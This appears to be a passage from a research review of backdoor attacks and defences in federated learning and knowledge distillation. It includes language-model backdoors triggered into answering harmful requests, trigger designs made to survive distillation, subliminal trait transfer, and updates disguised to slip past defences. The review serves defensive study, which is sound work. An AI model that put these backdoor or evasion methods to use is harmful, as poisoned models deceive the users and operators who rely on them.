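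The most important restriction is that the clients' data were IID in both the FedDistill experiments and those on *LiBRA*. ExpGuard, Cronus and the logit countermeasure all treat disagreement with the majority as a sign of attack, which is reasonable only if honest clients mostly agree. *Who to Trust?* (2025) studies federated distillation in which each client's private data cover only some of the classes, while the public dataset covers all of them. An honest client that has seen only cats and dogs will be wrong about every public picture of a truck. If only two of 20 clients have seen trucks, their predictions look like outliers, and a filter that discards outliers would remove the only useful information about that class.

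## Can distillation remove a backdoor from a poisoned model?

Distillation can remove a backdoor, but how well it works depends heavily on the setting. In the clearest success, it reduced the attack success rate from 91% to about 1%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 11 percentage points. The same defence failed on the same image benchmark when the clients' data differed slightly. In another system, a filter removed the backdoor and distillation mainly restored accuracy.

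### Why a student might not inherit a backdoor

A backdoored model might label pictures of planes correctly unless they have a small mark in the corner, in which case it labels them "horse". A new student model trained on the backdoored model's predictions for unmarked pictures learns the useful behaviour but has no obvious way to learn about the mark.

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) tested this on language models by distilling backdoored teachers into students with Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. Existing backdoors did not reliably transfer to the students, but one designed to survive distillation did.

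Averaging the logits of several teachers gives some protection even if a triggered input appears. Suppose two of ten teachers carry the backdoor. For a plane image containing the trigger, the eight clean models give "plane" a logit of 6 and "horse" a logit of 0, and the two backdoored models do the reverse. The averages are 4.8 for "plane" and 1.2 for "horse", so the student still learns the right answer. This only works if the attacker hasn't scaled up the backdoored models' logits.

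It also works only if the honest clients' models are clean, which is harder to ensure. Every client starts its local training from the global model. If that model already contains a backdoor, training on clean data may leave it in place, because clean inputs activate the responsible neurons weakly or not at all, as *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) points out. All ten teachers could then carry the backdoor, and averaging would not dilute it.

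The student may also start with a backdoor. In FedDF, its initial weights are the average of the clients' models, which may be backdoored. Distillation on clean inputs does little to remove a backdoor already in those weights, though it is unlikely to introduce a new one.

Sturluson, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *FedRAD*, provide some evidence on how much the starting weights matter, though for cruder attacks. Their server replaces FedDF's mean logits with the median for each image and class. It also counts how often each client supplied the median. If client $k$ has $n_k$ examples and supplied the median $c_k$ times, its share in the averaged starting model is

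$$p_k = \frac{n_k c_k}{\sum_j n_j c_j}.$$

The test used MNIST, with 10 malicious clients out of 30. When the attackers added heavy noise to their weights, median logits alone left an error rate of 81.0%, probably because the student still started from a plain average of the weights. Adding the median-based shares reduced the error to 5.4%, close to the 5.3% without an attack. When the attackers instead trained with every label set to 0, the error was 65.2% with mean logits, 8.3% with median logits and 5.9% with the full method.

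Sturluson and colleagues did not test backdoors. Their counts would probably miss one, because a well-made backdoored model produces ordinary logits on clean images.

### How DROP works

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *DROP*, designed a defence against backdoors that affect a single class. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a mark in the corner turns planes into horses. The clients upload weights as in FedAvg, and the server then does the following in each round:

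1. It treats each client's model as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters $A$ and $B$ with the smallest distance
$$d(A,B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2,$$
where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the clusters' average weights. It stops at two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspect.
2. It adds a fixed number of penalty points to the score of every client in the suspect cluster and subtracts a fixed number from everyone else's, with a minimum of zero. Clients with a positive score cannot contribute to the global model. The server can also ban clients whose scores get too high.
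3. It averages the remaining models, generates artificial images, and trains a "clone" of the global model to match the remaining clients' averaged logits on those images. The clone becomes the new global model.

The first step always produces two clusters, so it flags at least one client in every round, even when all the clients are honest. The penalty scores make this tolerable, since a client flagged by accident can work off its points and return.

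The third step adapts MAZE, a technique for stealing a model that the thief can only query. A generator produces images, and the clone learns to reproduce the target's outputs on them. DROP's server already holds the clients' models, so it can compute gradients through them directly. It also needs some clean examples to initialise the generator, typically no more than one client's dataset. With $\bar z(x)$ for the averaged logits and $z(x)$ for the clone's logits, the clone minimises

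$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|\bar z(x) - z(x)\big\|_1.$$

The generator has no information about the trigger, so its images are unlikely to contain it. They might not always be safe, though, because MAZE's generator searches for images on which the clone and the target give different outputs, and an image with the trigger could be one of these.

### Ten ways to train, seven failed defences

Syros and colleagues found that a backdoor's success depends on ordinary training settings. They varied the clients' learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the local data, then selected ten configurations in which an undefended CIFAR-10 model was at least 80% accurate and the attack succeeded at least 85% of the time. Low learning rates tended to help the attacker because they produce small updates that differ little from honest clients' updates.

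The attack used very little poisoned data. One fifth of the clients were malicious, and each added poisoned images equal to 1.25% of its clean data. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images split among 50 clients, each attacker added about a dozen images.

The researchers tested seven earlier defences in these configurations:

- Median takes the middle value of each weight.
- Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to the others.
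- FLTrust compares updates with one that the server computes on its own trusted data.
- FoolsGold reduces the influence of clients whose updates are suspiciously alike.
- FLARE compares the models' internal representations.
- FLAME looks for anomalous updates and clips them.
- FLIP has clients reconstruct possible triggers and train against them.

None of the seven defences gave consistent protection. In one configuration, with a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 64 and two local passes, the attack success rate was 85.5% without a defence and 53.4% with FLIP. With the other six defences it was between 83.0% and 95.3%, so several did no better than no defence.

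DROP reduced it to 1.3% in that configuration and to an average of 1.93% across all ten, with a worst result of 5.5%. But the model's average accuracy across the ten configurations also fell, from 86.3% without a defence to 72.7% with DROP. In the worst case, it fell from 83.0% to 62.6%. DROP reduced accuracy even when there were no attackers, reaching 76.1% in the configuration described above, compared with 87.6% for the undefended model. Syros and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the model-stealing step and suggest that a better distillation method could replace it.

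### What distillation contributes to DROP

DROPlet keeps DROP's clustering and penalty scores but omits distillation, so comparing the two shows what distillation adds. Unless stated otherwise, the results in the table are for a poisoning rate of 1.25% with 20% of clients malicious.

| Setting | Attack success, DROPlet | Attack success, DROP | Accuracy, DROPlet | Accuracy, DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
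| CIFAR-10, IID | 91.3% | 1.3% | 87.5% | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-10, IID, 2.5% poisoned | 0.1% | 1.1% | 87.1% | 76.5% |
| CINIC-10, IID | 16.0% | 1.2% | 74.1% | 65.7% |
| CINIC-10, IID, 2.5% poisoned, 40% malicious | 99.7% | 2.4% | 74.7% | 65.0% |
| EMNIST, IID | 1.5% | 0.8% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| EMNIST, $\alpha=10$ | 91.8% | 4.8% | 87.5% | 84.5% |
| EMNIST, $\alpha=1$ | 93.0% | 16.5% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha=100$ | 96.1% | 80.6% | 87.0% | 72.4% |
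| CIFAR-10, $\alpha=10$ | 94.4% | 93.0% | 86.1% | 73.1% |

When attackers poison 2.5% of their CIFAR-10 data, clustering alone catches them, and distillation only lowers accuracy. At 1.25%, clustering doesn't help, so the drop in the backdoor's success rate from 91.3% to 1.3% must come from distillation. The teachers in that experiment presumably included backdoored models that clustering missed, so the result is good evidence that a student can learn from poisoned teachers without picking up their backdoor.

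Distillation also worked against two more sophisticated attacks on CIFAR-10. Neurotoxin hides the backdoor in weights that honest training rarely changes, and Chameleon adapts the poisoned images to the features of similar clean ones. At 1.25% poisoning, Neurotoxin's success rate was 88.8% under DROPlet and 1.2% under DROP, while Chameleon's was 99.8% under DROPlet and 1.0% under DROP.

On EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, distillation with $\alpha = 1$ reduced attack success from 93.0% to 16.5% without reducing accuracy. This suggests that the clone didn't lose the backdoor just because it was a poor copy in general.

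The non-IID results on CIFAR-10 are much worse and hard to explain. At $\alpha = 100$, the number of images of a given class varies by only about 10% from client to client, yet the attack success rate rises from 1.3% in the IID experiment to 80.6%. Syros and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is a harder task with more varied images, but the IID experiment used the same images. Perhaps the backdoor became established in the global model in the early rounds and honest clients then inherited it, but the experiments don't test this. FLARE and FLAME did better at $\alpha = 100$, with attack success rates of 15.4% and 31.5%. Since real clients' data are rarely this similar, DROP's IID results are a poor guide to how it would perform in practice on tasks like CIFAR-10.

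### When attackers are the majority by chance

Clustering defences such as DROP's usually assume that most of the participants in a round are honest. This can fail even when most clients are honest, because the server picks the participants at random. Syros and colleagues give the example of 100 clients, 40 of them malicious, with 20 taking part in each round. If $M$ is the number of malicious participants, the binomial distribution gives

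$$P(M \ge 10) = \sum_{m=10}^{20}\binom{20}{m}\,0.4^m\,0.6^{20-m} \approx 0.24.$$

The probability of a strict malicious majority, 11 or more, is about 0.13. (These figures treat the draws as independent. Drawing 20 different clients from 100 gives about 0.22 and 0.10.)

The DROP paper gives a lower bound of about 0.34 for the same probability, which cannot be right. The error comes from misusing a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how likely extreme outcomes are. The bound shows that the probability is at most $(4 \times 0.4 \times 0.6)^{10} \approx 0.66$, but the paper subtracts this number from 1 and treats the result as a lower bound. The resulting formula also approaches 1 as the server samples more clients, whereas the true probability falls.

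At the corrected probability, attackers would make up at least half of the participants in about 49 of 200 rounds. When they hold the majority, the clustering step may flag the honest clients instead. The penalty scores are meant to limit the damage, since attackers collect points in the more common rounds where they are outnumbered. If only 20% of clients are malicious, the probability of at least 10 attackers among 20 participants drops to about 0.003.

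DROP's CIFAR-10 experiments were easier than this example. Each round used a random 25 of the 50 clients, so attackers had a majority in only about 7% of rounds even when 40% of all clients were malicious.

### Filtering first: Robust Knowledge Distillation

Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, also combine a filter with distillation, but the two parts play different roles. Their server first computes the cosine similarity between each client's weights $w_i$ and the current global model $w$:

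$$s_i = \frac{w_i^\top w}{\|w_i\|\,\|w\|}.$$

It groups these scores with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without a preset number of clusters, and treats the cluster with the highest average similarity as honest. Unlike DROP's rule, this doesn't depend on which group is larger, so it can in principle work when most clients are malicious. But it favours clients that barely change the global model, so an attacker who knows the rule could try to insert a backdoor through many small changes.

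Within the chosen cluster, the server computes the median of every weight and measures each model's distance from this median model. It keeps the models whose distance is at most $\mu_d + k\sigma_d$, where $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances and $k$ is a setting. It averages these models to get a student, then trains the student to match their averaged logits on unlabelled data, using KL divergence as the loss.

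The server therefore needs a lot of data. Its unlabelled set equals 16% of the total training data, which for CIFAR-10 would be 8,000 images. If the 30 clients in the experiments shared the other 42,000, each would have about 1,400 on average. Alharbi (2025) acknowledges in her doctoral thesis, *Robust Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Malicious Attacks*, that such a dataset may be impractical to assemble.

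Alharbi and colleagues tested the defence with 20%, 40% and 60% of the 30 clients malicious, on CIFAR-10, EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The data were mostly non-IID, and the attacks included triggers that adapt to the global model, triggers split among several clients, and malicious updates scaled down to look normal. They report accuracy above 80% and attack success below 17%, but present the results for individual attacks only as graphs. The thesis describes the defence as stable with up to 50% malicious clients in a comparison table, but with up to 60% in the chapter's conclusion.

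To find out which parts matter, the researchers removed them one at a time:

- Without clustering and median selection, distillation coped reasonably well with 20% malicious clients but much worse with 40%. At 60% the model largely followed the attackers.
- Without distillation, attack success remained low, but accuracy was about 20% lower.

Here the filter removes the backdoor and distillation restores accuracy, almost the reverse of DROP. The different attacks probably explain much of this. Alharbi and colleagues' attackers poisoned half of their local data, which should make their models easier to spot than those of DROP's attackers, who poisoned about 1%. The clients' data matter too. Averaging the weights of models trained on very different data gives a poor model, which distillation on real images can improve, as in FedDF. In DROP's main experiments the clients had similar data, so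 averaging did less damage, and distillation on generated images made the model worse.

One of the five attacks, ADBA, was designed to survive distillation. The attacker uses a "shadow" student to optimise the trigger so that the backdoor passes from teacher to student. Alharbi and colleagues adapted ADBA to federated learning. They report that their defence resisted it on CIFAR-10 at all three proportions of malicious clients, and did better than FedDF, FedRAD and another distillation method without a comparable filter. They did not repeat the component tests for this attack, so the filter may have excluded the malicious models before distillation began. In that case, the result doesn't show that distillation can clean a model with such a backdoor.

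Another of their experiments suggests that the early rounds are especially important. HDBSCAN needs a minimum cluster size, which the defence sets in round $r$ (counting from 0) to

$$Q = \max(2,\ \lceil 0.2N - r\rceil)$$

for $N$ clients. With 30 clients, $Q$ starts at 6 and reaches 2 in the fifth round. When the researchers fixed $Q$ at 2 from the start, with 40% malicious clients, the attack often succeeded; with the formula, it did not. If the code follows the formula, the two versions differ only in the first four rounds. This fits the concern that honest clients will preserve a backdoor once it has entered the global model.

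### Matching attention as well as predictions

A student that starts with a backdoor needs a training signal that can remove it, and predictions on clean images may not provide one. Attention distillation adds a second signal by also matching where in the image the two networks respond most strongly. If a layer has feature maps $F_1, \dots, F_K$, a common way to compute its attention map is

$$A(F) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} |F_k|^p,$$

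with $p = 2$, for example. This gives one value for each position in the image. During training, the student is penalised for the distance between its own normalised map and the teacher's.

*Neural Attention Distillation* introduced this defence for a single organisation that has a backdoored model and a little clean data. The organisation fine-tunes a copy of the model on the clean data, then uses the copy as a teacher and trains the original to match its attention maps. An attention map combines information from all the neurons in a layer, including inactive ones. According to the paper, matching individual feature maps would not work well because clean images barely activate the backdoor's neurons. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the success rate of BadNets, a standard backdoor attack that uses a fixed pattern as its trigger, to 3.81%.

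In federated learning, honest clients have clean data and can run the distillation themselves. In *Fed-NAD*, each honest client first trains a teacher on its own data and then uses it to clean the model it received. *SPFL* (2023) uses a similar approach and also examines attention maps. Before distillation, when an image contained the trigger, a white square in the corner, the student's attention was entirely on the square, and distillation moved it away. Two of the other defences in the comparison also produced models whose attention shifted little when the trigger was present, so this effect is not unique to distillation.

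A client with limited data, such as a hospital with only a few hundred scans or scans of only two diseases, may train a teacher that is free of backdoors but inaccurate. Malicious clients will also not clean their own models, so they can reintroduce the backdoor in the next round. *PFL-ALP* tries to address both problems by clustering on the server and giving each client a personalised model. *BadCleaner* uses attention distillation with several teachers, and *MultiKD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) extends the multi-teacher approach to federated learning on graphs, such as networks of molecules or users.

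### Where the clean teacher and clean data come from

All these methods need a source of clean behaviour, and much of the recent work looks for one that attackers cannot reach. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) takes its teacher from outside the federation. The teacher is CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions. The server trains the global model on its own dataset with the loss

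$$L = \mathrm{CE}(y, q_{\text{global}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{CLIP}} \,\|\, q_{\text{global}}\big),$$

where $y$ are the labels, $p_{\text{CLIP}}$ and $q_{\text{global}}$ are the two models' predictions, and $\beta$ sets the weight of CLIP's advice. Malicious clients cannot influence this teacher. It is likely to be most useful for everyday photographs, and less so for specialised tasks such as reading medical scans, where CLIP knows less than the clients do.

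A poisoned model can still be a useful teacher if the student starts without the backdoor. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* assumes that the server has identified an attacker and kept a record of its updates. The server subtracts all of these updates from the global model, which removes the attacker's contribution but damages the model. It then restores the model's performance through distillation, using the original poisoned model as the teacher. The method doesn't need the clients' help, but a separate method must identify the attacker first.

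Other methods try to avoid needing clean data. Adversarial distillation typically produces the inputs with a generator trained in competition with the student. *ADFL* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a defence against backdoors in federated learning, and *DSBP* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines it with several teachers to clean a model without any real samples. *FilterFL* (2025) also uses generators, but to extract what each client's model has learned, so that the server can reject backdoored models before averaging.

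*SCRUB-FL* (2026) postpones cleaning until after training. Each client trains a generator of suspicious patterns along with its classifier and uploads both. The server averages the classifiers as in FedAvg. It also averages the generators and stores the result to sanitise the finished model. This avoids cleaning in every round, but the model may contain a working backdoor until the end. Attackers could also target the generators. The server uses a simple average that includes those from malicious clients, so unless the server adds another check, a single attacker could scale up its generator and ruin the average, as in the model replacement attack on FedAvg.

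## When does distillation spread or strengthen an attack?

Distillation can strengthen an attack when honest clients use a poisoned global model as their teacher, most clearly when the clients' data differ widely. It can also transfer a backdoor to a student through clean inputs. Ordinary backdoors mostly don't transfer this way, but backdoors designed for distillation often do. Most of the evidence on backdoors comes from setups with one teacher and one student, so it is uncertain how well it applies to federated learning.

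### Honest clients with a poisoned teacher

In methods such as FedGKD, the global model serves as each client's teacher. If attackers have shifted that model, honest clients reproduce part of the shift and send it back to the server in their own updates.

A model with a single weight shows how this builds up. Suppose the honest clients' data favour the value $a$, but an attack has moved the global weight to $a+s$. A client that minimises

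$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-a)^2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(w-a-s)^2$$

ends at $w = a + \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}s$. Without distillation ($\beta=0$) it returns to $a$, while at $\beta=1$ it keeps half of the shift. If a fifth of the clients are malicious and push the average by $p$ in every round, the shift in the global model follows

$$s_{t+1} = 0.8\,\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\,s_t + p.$$

The shift settles at $p$ without distillation and at about $1.67p$ with $\beta=1$. Real clients stop training before the global model's influence has disappeared, so FedAvg also carries some of the shift forward and the difference is smaller.

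Khan and colleagues call this effect attack amplification and measured it in two methods for non-IID data. FedNTD makes the client match the global model's predictions for every class except the correct one. MOON compares the models' internal representations instead of their predictions. When the researchers strengthened either kind of matching, accuracy rose when there was no attack and fell when there was one.

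The attacks were untargeted. Malicious clients, 20% of the total, sent altered weights, and the server combined all the weights with a trimmed mean. The attackers knew this rule and had access to the honest clients' data. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that this proportion of malicious clients is unrealistic, but they chose it to match earlier work on defences.

### Moving the distillation to an earlier layer

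Their remedy, HYDRA-FL, attaches a small extra classifier to an early layer of the client's network and applies part of the distillation there. The client's loss becomes

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(y, q) + \frac{\beta}{b}\,D(q, q_s) + \gamma\, D(q_{\text{aux}}, q_s),$$

where $q$, $q_{\text{aux}}$ and $q_s$ are the outputs of the client's model, the extra classifier and the global model, and $D$ is the distillation loss. A larger $b$ weakens the matching at the final layer, and $\gamma$ sets its strength at the early one. The early layers detect simple features such as edges, which Khan and colleagues expect poisoning to affect less. The extra term still aims at the poisoned model's output, but it acts only on the extra classifier and the layers below it, so it doesn't pull on the later layers.

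The table gives test accuracy without an attack, then under attack. FedAvg has different figures in the two halves because the researchers matched its settings to each method.

| Method and data | FedAvg | Method alone | With HYDRA-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedNTD, MNIST | 92.1% / 74.5% | 93.0% / 58.1% | 92.7% / 76.7% |
| FedNTD, CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.05$ | 44.7% / 31.3% | 46.9% / 21.7% | 46.9% / 25.2% |
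| FedNTD, CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.1$ | 54.7% / 35.7% | 57.0% / 32.6% | 57.1% / 34.3% |
| FedNTD, CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.3$ | 66.3% / 42.5% | 68.0% / 46.7% | 68.1% / 47.0% |
| FedNTD, CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.5$ | 70.6% / 48.3% | 71.8% / 52.5% | 71.2% / 52.6% |
| FedNTD, CIFAR-100 | 26.2% / 12.9% | 29.1% / 13.9% | 28.9% / 14.3% |
| MOON, MNIST | 88.0% / 77.6% | 91.1% / 72.3% | 92.0% / 76.7% |
| MOON, CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.1$ | 57.8% / 40.9% | 58.8% / 39.9% | 60.1% / 43.6% |
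| MOON, CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.5$ | 63.1% / 60.2% | 63.3% / 57.2% | 63.3% / 59.9% |
| MOON, CIFAR-10, $\alpha=5$ | 71.2% / 68.4% | 71.0% / 67.0% | 70.6% / 68.4% |
| MOON, CIFAR-100 | 28.4% / 24.2% | 29.3% / 23.8% | 29.5% / 25.2% |

Amplification is clearest for FedNTD, whose accuracy under attack is 16 points below FedAvg's on MNIST and 10 points below on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha=0.05$. The effect disappears with less skewed data ($\alpha=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.5$), where FedNTD is more accurate than FedAvg with or without an attack. MOON does worse than FedAvg under attack in every row, but sometimes by only about a point or less, and the tables give no error ranges.

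Khan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that amplification is inherent in any method that aligns clients with the server. In a short derivation meant to support this, they assume what they set out to prove, that the loss falls as $\beta$ grows when all clients are honest and rises when some are malicious. For fixed weights, the derivative of the client's loss with respect to $\beta$ is the distillation loss, which for KL divergence is never negative, whether or not some clients are malicious. The claim therefore rests on the experiments, which support it mainly for highly skewed data.

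HYDRA-FL improves on the original method under attack in every row, though sometimes by less than half a point. With FedNTD, it still does worse than plain FedAvg at $\alpha=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the most skewed settings, where a method for non-IID data should be most useful.

The FedNTD results used $b=1$, which leaves the final-layer matching at full strength, so the extra classifier accounts for all of the improvement in those results. Raising $b$ to 4 increased accuracy under attack at $\alpha=0.05$ from 25.2% to 28.8%, still below FedAvg's 31.3%. In the MOON version on MNIST, cutting the final-layer coefficient from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy under attack from 68.7% to 76.7%. An operator who expects attacks could get part of the benefit by distilling less, but would lose some accuracy when there is no attack.

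None of these experiments involved a backdoor. Training a model to match a backdoored model's predictions on clean data might transfer little of the backdoor, but it could make a backdoor already in honest clients' models fade more slowly.

### Backdoors that survive distillation

A student trained only on clean inputs can inherit a backdoor only if the backdoor affects the teacher's outputs on those inputs. Most backdoors barely affect these outputs because attackers choose unusual triggers to avoid activating the backdoor by accident.

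*Pay Attention to the Triggers* tested whether six existing backdoors in Llama 2 language models passed from teacher to student during distillation. Each backdoor made the model answer harmful requests when its trigger was present. The backdoors succeeded in 10% to 93% of cases in the teachers but in less than 6% in the students. The trigger words were rare or absent in the instructions used for distillation.

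The paper's own backdoor uses a trigger made of words that are common individually but seldom appear together. The full trigger almost never occurs during distillation, so the teacher's answers look normal. Each word alone still makes the hidden behaviour slightly more likely, and the student learns this from the teacher's probabilities. To test this explanation, the researchers removed every example containing a trigger word, then gradually put them back. The backdoor passed to the student more strongly as they restored more examples.

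The paper reports success rates of up to about 60% in students, but some of its figures for harmful requests are weak evidence that the backdoor transferred. A Qwen student gave harmful answers 63.3% of the time with the trigger and 45.3% without it, so distillation had mostly damaged its safety training in general. When Llama 2 was distilled into Mistral, the trigger made no difference (20.7% with it and 21.1% without). The evidence is clearer for a backdoor that makes the model reply in French. Across three pairs of models, students replied in French to 50% to 69% of prompts with the trigger and less than 4% of prompts without it.

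*INK* (2023) applies a similar idea to images, using natural image features as the trigger. Ordinary images also have these features, so the teacher mislabels some of the clean distillation data and the student learns from the wrong labels. The backdoor worked about as well in students as in the teacher, or better, while four ordinary backdoors usually failed to transfer.

The attacker in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* has to guess which data the victim will use, although the backdoor often transferred even when the guess was wrong. In federated distillation, a malicious client knows this data because it receives the public dataset.

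In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) question whether some reported successes involve a backdoor. They re-implemented ADBA, the distillation-resistant attack that Alharbi and colleagues adapted to federated learning, and applied its trigger to clean CIFAR-10 models. Clean students chose the attacker's class for 85% to 97% of the images, compared with 90% to 97% for students of a backdoored teacher. A trigger like this is an adversarial perturbation, a pattern that fools models nobody has tampered with. Distillation can't remove this weakness by filtering out the teacher's hidden behaviour, and a high success rate doesn't show that a backdoor has survived. Researchers can check whether the trigger depends on a backdoor by also testing it on a clean model.

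Wang and Zhao's own attack passes that check, because its trigger made clean models choose the attacker's class less than 6% of the time. In students distilled from a backdoored teacher, the attack succeeded 61% to 99.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 70% to 99% of the time on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Ordinary accuracy usually fell by less than 3 points. The students had different architectures from the teacher, and the attacker had no access to the images used for distillation. Wang and Zhao think the backdoor is so entangled with the teacher's normal behaviour that it slightly biases the outputs on clean images.

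### Backdoors that appear only after distillation

Testing a teacher for backdoors before distillation can miss an attack that later appears in its students. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a teacher that classifies images correctly even when they contain the trigger, while students distilled from it on clean data misclassify them. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 1.5% of images in a ResNet-50 teacher and on 77% to 99.9% in its students. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, it worked on 2.1% in the teacher and 53% to 92% in the students.

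The student has to learn the teacher's good behaviour on triggered images, so if the distillation data contain no such images, it may inherit a weakness without the correction that hides it. Neural Cleanse, a standard test that tries to reconstruct a model's trigger, did not identify the attacker's class in any of three teachers and wrongly flagged two other classes in one of them.

The results depend on the trigger. When Chen and colleagues replaced their specially fitted trigger with a simple white patch, the success rate in students fell to 1–2%. Wang and Zhao suspect that the fitted trigger is another adversarial perturbation, which the teacher has learned to resist and the student has not. In their test of a simplified version of the attack, it succeeded on more than half of the images in students only when the trigger was strong enough to make a clean teacher choose the attacker's class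 about 88 percentage points more often.

The simplified version leaves out the step in which the attacker simulates distillation, so it doesn't fully explain the original attack. Chen and colleagues' results without that step ranged from 5% to 84%, well below those of the full attack. But under either explanation, the defender's problem is that the student is vulnerable even though the teacher passes inspection.

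A server that distils its clients' models therefore can't rely on checking the uploaded models and should also test the student. The attacks may succeed less often against a federated server than in these experiments, which used one teacher, because the server usually averages several teachers, and this can dilute a slight bias in one of them.

### Clean teachers with poisoned inputs

An attacker can also backdoor the student by poisoning the distillation data, even if the teacher is clean. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds a trigger to some of the images, along with other changes that make the teacher assign them to the attacker's class. The student learns to associate the trigger with that class, and the attack worked even when only 10% of the images were poisoned.

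Some federated systems generate their public dataset with a large pretrained model. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) examines what happens if that dataset is contaminated. Every client first trains on the synthetic data and acquires the backdoor, which training on a small private dataset is unlikely to remove. The clients then exchange predictions on the same data. Their predictions on triggered inputs all match the attacker's answer, so the consensus does too, and each round of distillation reinforces the backdoor.

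All the clients in this attack can be honest. Cronus, ExpGuard and other rules that rely on disagreement among clients would not detect the attack, because the clients agree on the wrong answer.

### Distillation as a disguise

Matching the global model can also help a malicious client hide. Standard backdoor training relabels images that contain the trigger, which pushes the model away from what honest clients are learning and makes the update easier to spot. In *A Knowledge Distillation-Based Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) had attackers distil from the current global model while training the backdoor, so that their updates looked more like honest ones.

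With plain averaging on CIFAR-10, this raised the final attack success rate from about 80% to 95% for a single attacker and from about 90% to 98% for four attackers working together. These figures are for the version of the attack that also uses distillation to reinforce the backdoor directly. The improvement can't come from escaping detection, because plain averaging accepts every update.

On CIFAR-10, the Multi-Krum defence never accepted the single attacker's ordinary update but often accepted the disguised one. The FLAME defence still limited a single attacker to about 30% success, but four attackers reached about 92%. On EMNIST, both defences stopped most versions of the attack, probably because malicious updates stand out more on a simpler task. A stronger disguise could weaken the backdoor.

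The test conditions favoured the attackers. They took part in every round, and in the four-attacker experiments they made up a third of the 12 participants. In the CIFAR-10 experiments they also started from a pretrained model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated inputs

The attacks on clean distillation data described above need some link between the trigger and the data. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait from its teacher by learning from outputs with no obvious link to that trait, particularly when both models started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in language models as a safety concern. *Distributed Subliminal Learning* (Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) turned it into a method of collaborative training.

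In the first experiment, three participants each fine-tuned a copy of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to have a favourite animal (cat), food (pasta) or tree (maple). Each participant then asked its model to continue 40,000 sequences of random numbers and sent only the continuations to a coordinator. The coordinator trained a fresh copy of the original model on the combined numbers.

That model named all three favourites. Its retention, measured as the increase over the original model in the share of answers that contained the favourite word, averaged 94.56%. This compares with 97.54% in the participants' own models and 87.76% when the coordinator averaged the weights that the participants had added in fine-tuning.

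In the second experiment, the participants passed on a skill. Ten of them fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and again sent only number sequences. The coordinator's model answered 32.2% of the test problems correctly, up from 10.2% for the original model. The participants' own models averaged 58.9%, so the coordinator's model improved a little less than half as much as theirs did. The original score seems low for this model, and the test required an exact final answer, so some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format rather than from better mathematics.

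Fenoglio and colleagues also tested a federated version for images, in which 20 clients send logits for random images. On MNIST, the shared model reached 96.8% accuracy, close to FedAvg's 97.3%, even though the server used no digit images for distillation. On CIFAR-10, it was about 10 percentage points less accurate than FedAvg.

Their analysis explains why this works when the models share a starting point. Let $\delta_k$ be the change that participant $k$ makes to the shared weights, $p_k$ its share in the average, and $\delta$ the change in the student. If the changes are small, the distillation loss is approximately

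$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k\,(\delta-\delta_k)^\top H\,(\delta-\delta_k).$$

The matrix $H$ describes how strongly each possible weight change affects the outputs on the random inputs. The loss is smallest when $\delta=\sum_k p_k\delta_k$, which is the weighted average that FedAvg computes. The student therefore recovers the average of the participants' changes, except for any part that doesn't affect the outputs on those inputs, without access to their weights.

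This exception matters for backdoors. Suppose a model outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_2$ is non-zero only if the trigger is present. If a backdoor changes only $w_2$ in the teacher, the teacher's outputs on clean inputs stay normal, so the student learns nothing about the change from them. If the distillation inputs contain random values of $x_2$, the student can learn the change exactly. In a neural network, the same weights serve many purposes, so a backdoor may also affect the outputs on inputs without the trigger. Random images might reveal more of the backdoor than ordinary photographs, because they vary every pixel, including those the trigger would occupy.

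A defender therefore can't assume that hidden behaviour won't transfer just because the distillation inputs contain no trigger. But Fenoglio and colleagues transferred preferences and skills, not backdoors, and they leave malicious participants for future work. Like a backdoor, the preferences showed up on questions absent from the distillation data, but nobody had trained the model to suppress them except in response to a rare trigger.

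*Pay Attention to the Triggers* tested six ordinary backdoors in an experiment that was not federated. The backdoors mostly did not transfer from the teachers to the student, even though all the models were Llama 2 and probably shared much of their starting weights. A shared starting point is evidently not enough to transfer every backdoor.

Not all federated methods provide that starting point. FedDF does, because its student starts close to all of its teachers, but FedMD's mixed architectures and FedDistill's restarts in each round rule it out. Restarting the student from random weights should weaken subliminal transfer, but it would not stop an attack like Wang and Zhao's, which passed a backdoor to students that shared neither weights nor architecture with the teacher.

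## Can distillation pass on resistance to adversarial examples?

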